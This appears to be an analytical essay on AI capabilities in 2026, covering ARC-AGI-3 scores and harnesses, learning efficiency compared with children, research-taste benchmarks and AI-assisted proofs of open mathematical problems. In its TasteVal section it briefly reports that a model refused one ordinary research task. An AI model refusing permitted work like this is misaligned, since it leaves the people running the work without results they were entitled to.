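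Later harnesses raised scores further without changing the models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the moves so far, and use it to plan. Two Claude models together reached 99% on the public games in July, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. The models of the time could therefore do far more than their official scores suggested. But people had told them which method to use, and the public games are easier than the private ones.

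Astra's harness kept the model's reasoning and summarized long histories, much like the two settings in OpenAI's July test, but it did not supply a method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet had already accepted such settings as fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, anyone could use them, and testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The table gives four models' scores with the standard harness and their highest listed scores. For the OpenAI and Google models, the highest scores came from a provider's harness.

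| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to the harness, which is right about the last 37 points. But the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a harness with memory gives a fairer comparison with people. The harness also can't explain the progress from one model to the next. With the foundation's own harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. With retained reasoning and compaction, it rose from 38.3% on the easier public games to 99.9% on private ones.

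Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's harness, compared with 35.2% with the standard one. What a model can do depends on its harness as well as its weights, so a low score used in a forecast may reflect a fault in the test set-up that a developer can fix in weeks.

### Practice on similar puzzles

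The foundation also attributes high scores to practice. In its technical report on the 2025 contest, ARC Prize argued that the reasoning of frontier models was still limited by "knowledge coverage". On this view, a reasoning model can master a field only if its pretraining covered the field well and a computer can check its answers exactly. The paper on ARC-AGI-3 says human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of a field. This overstates the difference, because people also reason much better about subjects they know. But if models need dense coverage and people don't, premise 2 holds only where developers have paid for that coverage.

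One piece of evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining the numbers. In its written reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses, so it must have learned them in training. The public puzzles are on the web, so this may have happened without anyone intending to train for the test. The color references also do not establish how much the training raised the score.

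The foundation suspects that some models have had a huge amount of practice, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by computer, and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. A private test puzzle would then resemble several practice puzzles even though nobody had leaked it. NVARC's success in 2025 also relied on artificially generated puzzles. In Chollet's terms, this training adds so much experience to the bottom of the fraction that a high score is little evidence of intelligence.

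To make such practice less useful, the foundation released only 25 of its 135 games and deliberately made the 110 private ones different. Developers could still have produced many lookalike games in the five months between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's result. Tufa Labs won the December ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system designed for the contest that could run offline, so a high score on these games does not require a general-purpose frontier model.

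Practice explains Astra's efficiency on the private games less well than it explains scores on ARC-AGI-2. Practice on similar games can teach general habits, such as testing one control at a time, but a player still has to discover each new game's rules during play. If training on many games gives a model good habits for learning new ones, the model has acquired some of the ability that Chollet wanted to measure. It is still uncertain how far those habits extend beyond small grid games.

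### Cost compared with people

Astra learned the games in fewer actions than people but cost much more. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 per game. The human testers received $115 per session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is at most about $18 per game, so Astra cost roughly 19 times as much.

ARC Prize also considers energy alone. A brain uses about 20 watts, which costs less than a tenth of a cent per game at ordinary electricity prices. This makes the gap look enormous, but it compares a person's energy use with the retail price of a commercial service, which covers much more than electricity. Comparing fees is fairer but still flawed, since the testers often failed and Astra almost never did.

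For premise 3, the trend in price matters more than the price in any one month. Astra performed better and was cheaper to run when it could keep its earlier reasoning. On games that it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the one that kept this reasoning. The cost of solving ARC-AGI-2 also fell within a year, which is another reason not to treat the first price of a new ability as permanent. Still, Chollet's definition covers all the resources that go into a skill, and counting only actions leaves out the resource on which Astra compares worst with people.

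### Moving goalposts

Each time models have mastered a version of ARC-AGI, the foundation has produced another on which they fail. The foundation says this is intentional. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each version to measure the gap that remains. A critic could say that this moves the goalposts, though the definition has stayed the same.

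The gaps were real when the foundation found them. In March 2026, ordinary people could learn, within minutes, games that the best models could hardly play. But the foundation looks for tasks that people find easy and models find hard, so each new version of the benchmark is almost certain to begin with a low score. A low score shows that some gap exists, but not how large the gap is across everything people do or how long it will last.

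The time it takes to close each gap is better evidence. ARC-AGI-1 took five years, from 2019 until o3's result in December 2024. A model passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after about 16 months, and on ARC-AGI-3 after less than six. In July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 would disappear when models got better memory or became better at unfamiliar games. By September, both had happened. The low scores in March were therefore not a lasting limit on this kind of AI.

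The foundation said at the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was generally intelligent, and it repeated this when Astra's score came close to perfect. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player never has to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing, deal with other people or work for months without knowing whether an approach will succeed.

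ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, is meant to test what the foundation calls the invention gap. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize says it is also exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Scoring will be the hard part, because a grid puzzle has one right answer and a game has a winning state, but a test of invention has to give credit for good ideas that its designers did not think of. It also needs a definition of "new" that doesn't exclude most human inventions.

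## Why models need far more data than people, and what follows

The ARC-AGI-3 scores ignore pretraining, where models learn far less efficiently than people. A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, and the 8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier trained on 15 trillion tokens:

15 trillion / 100 million = 150,000

A token is about three quarters of a word, so the ratio in words falls to about 110,000. BabyLM, an annual contest in training models on about as much language as a child encounters, makes a similar comparison for Chinchilla, which was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

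The figure for children is a rough estimate. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, calculates an upper limit of 105 million words by the age of four, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The essay puts the true number 10 to 100 times lower, yet four-year-olds can already hold a conversation.

### Sight, evolution and breadth

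Children also learn from what they see. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

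16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 115 trillion bytes

At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens come to 60 trillion bytes. By this count, the child has received about twice as much data as the model.

However, most of what a child sees is nearly the same as a moment earlier. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that five-year-olds see little variety because they spend most of their time at home (*Ilya Sutskever*). If 99% of the visual data were redundant, about 1.2 trillion bytes would remain. Compressed at Chinchilla's predicted loss, the model's text would take up about 5 trillion bytes, so the model would have four or five times as much data as the child, instead of 150,000 times. But this correction matters more for knowledge of the physical world than for language, since children who are blind from birth also learn to speak.

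The Believer in Patel's debate makes a different correction, arguing that people start with knowledge that evolution built up over hundreds of millions of years. *AI Learning Efficiency* replies that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, which must describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. The genome can't contain any particular language either, because genes don't vary by language. This rules out a large inherited store of facts, but people could still inherit an excellent method of learning, since a method can be very short. The program that trains a language model, for example, takes up far less than 700 megabytes.

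Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain how quickly people learn to see and move. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because a five-year-old's eyesight is already good enough for driving. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever infers that people may have a better learning algorithm than models. That is plausible, though people may also be reusing abilities that evolved for language and planning.

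The last correction is for breadth. A model's training text covers many languages and most academic subjects, while a child learns one or two languages and knows a small part of the world. Much of the text is also useless, and the Believer describes most of it as irrelevant e-commerce junk. So the ratio of 150,000 greatly overstates how much more data a model needs to learn what a child learns.

### Training on a child's share of words

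A fairer test gives a model as many words as a child hears and examines what it learns. The BabyLM challenge has done this since 2023. Its Strict track allows 100 million words and its Strict-Small track 10 million. The organizers supply a collection that includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles, though contestants can assemble their own. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the challenge was started because large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a child and still do worse than people on many tests.

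The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that some models limited to 100 million words of training data did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly, every entry scored below both the Llama model and people. Another study from the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation.

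Progress has been uneven, and no entry in the 2025 Strict track beat the best baseline, which used the previous year's winning method. The most effective entries changed the network's design or its training objective. Many contestants ordered the training material from easy to hard, but this worked less well.

One of the tests asks for the past tense of invented verbs, such as "veed". Scores didn't change for the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have been moving from memorization to a general rule, as the network that learned modular addition did.

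The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores in early May were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes a model that led the new track when submitted, scoring 11 points above the baseline. Its developers had a larger language model summarize and translate the training text. This shows that better text can partly replace more text, but a model trained this way on a child-sized amount of text benefits indirectly from the larger model's far bigger training set.

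*AI Learning Efficiency* says the approach behind language models is fundamentally incompatible with learning a language from only millions of tokens. The BabyLM results refute this for grammar but support it better for understanding and conversation, where models trained on child-sized data remain well behind.

### Three kinds of learning efficiency

People who call models inefficient learners may mean that models learn language slowly from scratch, that they can't easily pick up a new fact or job afterwards, or that they learn poorly from what is in the prompt. Models perform very differently on these three kinds of learning.

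| Kind of learning | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A first language, from scratch | At most about 100 million words | Good grammar from 100 million words, but much broader ability takes vastly more |
| A new fact or job, after training | Often one explanation for a fact, and months of practice for a job | Many rewordings for a fact, and no change to the parameters in ordinary use |
| A new task, within a prompt | Minutes for a simple game | Often fewer actions than a person, but nothing lasts beyond the session unless the harness saves it |

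Models are weakest in the middle row. The Skeptic in Patel's debate points out that a child who learns that the sun is at the center of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, but a model with no training in astronomy could not absorb that insight from a single copy of Copernicus. The reversal curse experiments support this, because GPT-3 still couldn't use facts in reverse after training on 30 rewordings of each one.

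Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after initial training. Sutskever thinks a human being isn't a general intelligence in the usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies heavily on continual learning instead. On this view, a superintelligence might start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Today's models, by contrast, start a job with enormous knowledge but improve little by doing it.

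Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that needing so much data makes models much less useful at work. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but it can't work as Patel's video editor. An editor learns an employer's preferences from months of comments, many of them too vague to write down as rules. The software around a model can save notes for it to read in later sessions, but someone has to put the lesson into words first, and the notes have to fit in the prompt. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030, because results in AI research are easy to measure and progress there could produce systems that learn better.

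### From inefficient learning to distant general intelligence

The skeptical argument has several steps:

- Models need far more data than people to reach the same level of skill.
- They need it because they generalize poorly.
- General intelligence requires learning new things efficiently.
- More scale won't fix this, so it will take a breakthrough.
- That breakthrough is a long way off.

For many skills, the evidence supports the first step, although the raw ratio exaggerates the gap. The second step is less certain, because some data is necessary however well a system generalizes. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model can reproduce millions of such facts only if they were in its training data.

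The best-known defense of the second step is Sutskever's claim that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." His example is a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compares such models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who also did well but practiced for only 100 hours. Sutskever suspects that developers unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which would explain why models do better on tests than at work.

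This is an expert's judgment from experience, and the interview includes no measurement of the size of the difference. It also came before models learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people. That result is hard to reconcile with a large deficit in every kind of learning, but models may still have one in learning that has to last or that comes without clear feedback. As Patel said in the interview, a researcher can teach a student by discussing work and showing code, without designing a reward for each lesson.

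*AI Learning Efficiency* treats efficient learning as part of what general intelligence means, which is close to Chollet's definition. On this view, a system that is bad at learning has only narrow intelligence, whatever else it can do. Under either definition, such a system could still be useful or harmful.

The Skeptic argues that scale won't help, because if the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input left GPT-4 with mediocre reasoning, two billion years might not be enough either. Models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, so its mediocre reasoning was not the limit. But much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and better data, so it is unclear whether more of the same pretraining would have been enough.

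The last step is the weakest, because knowing that a breakthrough is needed doesn't let us predict when it will come. Sutskever thinks people's ability to learn so well proves that it is possible. He claims to have ideas about how to do it, but declined to explain them. He also says human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could be an obstacle.

### Replacing data with computing power

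One reply is that developers can make up for scarce data with more computing power. A bigger network alone would not do this. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for finite data doesn't depend on the size of the model. For 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, it is

410.7 / (133 million)^0.28 ≈ 2.18 nats

Even with unlimited parameters, a model trained on 133 million tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.69 + 2.18 = 3.87 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2% for the right token. With 15 trillion tokens, the predicted loss would be 1.77 nats, which corresponds to 17%. These figures are rough, because 133 million tokens is far below the range of the original experiments, and the formula assumes that the model reads each text at most once.

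Training on the same text repeatedly helps. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, models that made more passes through their data did better, so the organizers introduced a limit of ten passes. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules still don't limit the amount of computation. Under the new limit, however, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computing power and scores in the Strict tracks, where how contestants used that power mattered more.

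Computing power can also produce new data. Reinforcement learning does this when a computer can check the answers, and developers can also use computing power to generate or filter ordinary text. Patel reports a study that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and artificially generated text. So developers can get more from each token, but this helps least with jobs like video editing, where both examples and reliable feedback are scarce.

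### Sharing what one copy learns

Another reply is that copies of an AI system can share what they learn. Developers train a model once and can then run it in thousands of places, whereas every child has to learn to read separately. Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies of a model could learn different jobs at the same time and combine what they had learned. Such a model could become superintelligent in practice even if no copy learned faster than a person.

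Suppose a new employee needs 1,000 hours to become productive, and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience. The model then needs a million hours, which 10,000 copies would collect in 100 hours. Poor sample efficiency would then hardly delay the model in a common job such as customer support.

The calculation assumes that developers can merge the copies' experience without damaging existing skills, and that the copies face similar problems. It doesn't hold for knowledge that only one workplace can provide. If a company has one video editor, 10,000 copies can't get 10,000 times as much feedback from it. The same limit applies to research in fields with only a few experiments to learn from. Today's models also learn little on the job, so their copies would have little to merge.

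### Slow training, fast learner

Inefficient training can also produce an efficient learner. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains that can learn a game in minutes, and something similar seems to happen in pretraining. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models with instructions in a prompt, but the models had been trained on too little text to learn reliably from a prompt. They cite research showing that a mechanism needed for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times the BabyLM limit of about 133 million. Some of the data that makes training look wasteful therefore helps the model learn faster later.

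There are limits, though, to what a model can learn from its prompt. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion parameters on 88 billion tokens of text that excluded anything taught after fifth grade in American schools. Larger models did better on material they had covered and slightly better on the next steps of the same topics. But performance on more advanced material didn't meaningfully improve with model size, reinforcement learning or teaching through examples in the prompt. The result for teaching in the prompt is the most informative, because people also need to be taught material beyond fifth grade. However, these models are small, and their narrow training may have given them less practice at learning than frontier models get.

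The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model learns from a limited number of experiments. The model has to improve an AI system, for example by choosing better training data. It proposes an experiment, a separate coding model carries it out, and the first model uses the results to choose the next one. Each attempt can use a single chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human researchers, at least two per task, worked with the same coding model under the same limits. The best human attempt on each of the eight tasks became the baseline.

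The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

for reaching the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores, which ignore how quickly a model reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration.

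So a model that needed far more text than any person does can still need fewer experiments than an expert. But *TasteVal* counts only the computing time used by the experiments, not by pretraining, and it lets the model write unlimited reasoning between experiments. It also tests only learning within a session, not whether a model remembers anything for the next project, so it doesn't address Patel's complaint about video editing.

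Unlike most research, the tasks also gave a fast and reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance with so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted the harder version without scores. The models were also worse than the best experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

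If efficient learning requires a new idea, it matters whether AI can find one. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

*TasteVal* also gives every researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test the choice of problems. Another benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (2026), suggests that models are weaker at deciding what to work on. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published. The models were fairly good at finding the directions those fields would take but much worse at turning them into specific approaches. Matching what people publish is an imperfect standard, since a better idea might be one that nobody else had. Experienced researchers also disagree about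 which ideas are good. Anthropic built a benchmark from safety researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers only 77% of the time.

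## Solving open mathematical problems as a test of the interpolation reading

Unsolved problems in mathematics are one of the best tests of whether models only interpolate, because a computer can determine whether a proof is correct, while researchers can argue for years about whether an idea is good. By September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had agreed in a declaration that language models could solve major problems in many areas of the subject. Tao (2026) published the declaration on the group's behalf in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration objected to what the AI companies were doing, so the signatories had little reason to exaggerate the models' abilities.

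### Why a proof is good evidence

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so the contamination that spoiled older benchmarks matters much less. It may still have memorized the methods, and sometimes a solution exists in unpublished work. Lucky guesses are a serious worry with short numerical answers but not with proofs, because a proof can have thousands of steps and one bad step can ruin it.

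Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. People still have to check that the formal statement, which is usually short even when the proof is long, means what it should. For example, if someone formalized the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but mistakenly let 1 count as a prime, Lean could certify a proof of the wrong claim.

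Translating ordinary proofs into this form used to be slow, and AI was bad at it. The formal versions of 26 textbooks that Meta published in May 2026 were full of errors. In September a group of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Models can therefore check much more of their own mathematics than they could a year ago.

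### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function. For numbers s above 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts it, the hypothesis is that all the zeros of this function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. It gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the standard estimate is too high by about 38,000. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is always less than √x × ln x / 8π, except when x is small. For a trillion, this is

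1,000,000 × 27.6 / 25.1 ≈ 1.1 million

Computers had checked huge numbers of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so no search through them could prove the hypothesis.

Claude made its first contribution in August 2026, when people at Anthropic asked an unreleased version to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it proved that a larger share of the zeros lies on the line than anyone had shown before. According to TechSpot, the human input was mostly encouragement, such as telling the model to keep going. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it, and that two of the company's mathematicians then did.

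People contributed much more to the full proof in November. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, described the work in a note that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him.

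One of these steps shows the kind of contribution Claude made. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a similar hypothesis about function fields, number systems in which the problem is easier. Stepanov counted points using repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point of interest, there are at most 100 such points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, a length that Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. For the numbers up to a million, the chain would have 1,000 lifts.

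Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs by the next day. According to Michael Rubinstein's account of the proof, a 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and computer checks confirmed that version too.

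### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and f is an outside force. The second term on the left lets the flow carry its own motion along, which can concentrate it in ever smaller regions. The viscosity term spreads motion out. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether concentration can ever win, so that a smooth flow reaches an infinite speed in a finite time. The official statement accepts a blowup under an outside force, provided that the force is itself smooth.

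OpenAI published a blowup of this kind in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof. About 10,000 of its agents took 88 hours to find it. But as *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) emphasizes, people had already done important research on the problem, and how much credit the AI deserves is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working with Alpöge on a rival proof. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

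If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that someone else had found, which is difficult but much less original. If OpenAI is right, they found the plan as well. This dispute makes the case weaker evidence of new ideas than the Riemann proof, although the finished proof was new either way. Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI for their own proof. Their proof, released on the same day as the Riemann proof, gives a blowup with no outside force, which is a stronger result.

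### Hundreds of problems at once

One or two famous successes could be unrepresentative, perhaps because those problems happened to suit AI. On October 6, OpenAI provided a larger sample by publishing 372 results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of them, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

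*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) measured the whole wave of results, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

The number of papers that mention a problem reflects its prominence rather than its difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, appears in many papers because their theorems assume it. A count also doesn't distinguish problems an AI solved alone from those a mathematician solved with AI. Still, mathematicians had known about these problems for years and had good reason to solve them, so most were probably not easy problems that people had overlooked.

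djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is the kind of result that search should suit best, because one object is enough and is often easy to check. In July, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture in this way. The conjecture is that polynomial maps satisfying a certain condition can always be reversed by another polynomial map, so a single exception disproves it. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in the October release, 78 of 372, or 21%. Most of the AI results therefore required a general argument.

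### Three grades of novelty

The claim that models only recombine known parts is empty if the parts are small enough. Every Lean proof consists of elementary steps that Lean already allows, and so would any proof a human could ever formalize. The claim means something only if the parts are methods that mathematicians would recognize. It then helps to distinguish three grades of novelty:

- **A new combination of known methods** solves a problem with techniques that already exist, but that nobody had put together in this way.
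- **A new method** is a technique missing from the literature that could also work on other problems. Stepanov's use of repeated zeros was one.
- **A new concept or question** changes what mathematicians study. Riemann supplied one in 1859 by asking where the zeros of the zeta function lie.

The clearest example of a new combination comes from the October release. Roman Sauer's favorite trick replaces a smooth space with a related object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions deeply creative. A defender of the recombination view can accept both claims, because the trick was already published and the model's achievement was finding where else it applied.

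Claude's August result probably counts as a new method. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford and a Fields medallist, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide." Maynard had no stake in Anthropic's success, and the people involved in the result had contributed little mathematics. This is the best evidence that a model has gone beyond recombining known methods, though Maynard hedged with "seems" and was speaking soon after the announcement. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits all 372 October papers with clever new ideas but adds that people have yet to understand them, so his praise is more a first impression than an assessment.

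The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to grade. In March, Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that the problem would almost certainly require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, so the proof should be at least a remarkable new combination. Alpöge's note describes one of the two starting ideas as new and shocking and Claude's later steps as a source of awe, which suggests the proof is more than that. But Alpöge works for Anthropic, and the note does not make clear who first had the shocking idea. Its timeline begins with one of OpenAI's October results, so some of the starting material may have come from another company's AI.

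The form of the proof makes independent judgment difficult. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it therefore isn't a real proof, because a proof has to give people insight. They may be right about what mathematicians should value, but what matters for the interpolation reading is that Claude helped to construct a correct argument that did not exist before.

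None of these mathematicians credits a model with a new concept or question. People had posed all the problems, including the one about how many zeros lie on the line.

### Cheap checking and massive search

One surviving deflationary claim is that AI succeeds in mathematics by making a vast number of attempts and using a computer to discard the bad ones. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this description best. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century.

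The October results fit it much less well. OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost roughly $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August at under $2,000 each, Willison pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many attempts had failed. In October, about one problem in 11 yielded a result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's time.

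Search alone also explains little, because there are too many possible proofs to try. Ten plausible choices at each of 100 steps would give 10^100 of them. A model that finds a proof within 20 million tokens must be very good at judging which steps are worth trying, even on a problem nobody has solved.

A better version of the claim is that this judgment was possible because answers were easy to check, which let reinforcement learning reward correct ones. That is probably true, and it limits where we should expect similar success, but it doesn't show that the judgment is only interpolation.

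The model produced no result on 91% of the problems. Perhaps it solved the ones closest to published work and failed on the rest, as Chollet's account of interpolation would predict. Nobody has measured how far the 4,000 problems were from the literature, so the October results can't rule this out. The Riemann hypothesis counts against this explanation, because people had said in advance that it would require something new. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky says one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

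### The leap to a new idea

Tom Zahavy argued in 2026 that language models cannot make the leap to a new idea. His claim resembles the Skeptic's point about relativity in Patel's debate, and it could be true even of a model that excels at working out the consequences of existing ideas.

Recent work on elliptic curves fits Zahavy's argument. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians want to know which solutions are rational, meaning x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One rational solution is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at this point meets it again at another rational solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its rational solutions, apart from a finite number of exceptions.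 This curve has rank 1.

Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches extended a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, without even combining known methods in a new way. They did not address the open question of whether the rank can grow without limit. This is the pattern that the claim about easy checking and massive search predicts.

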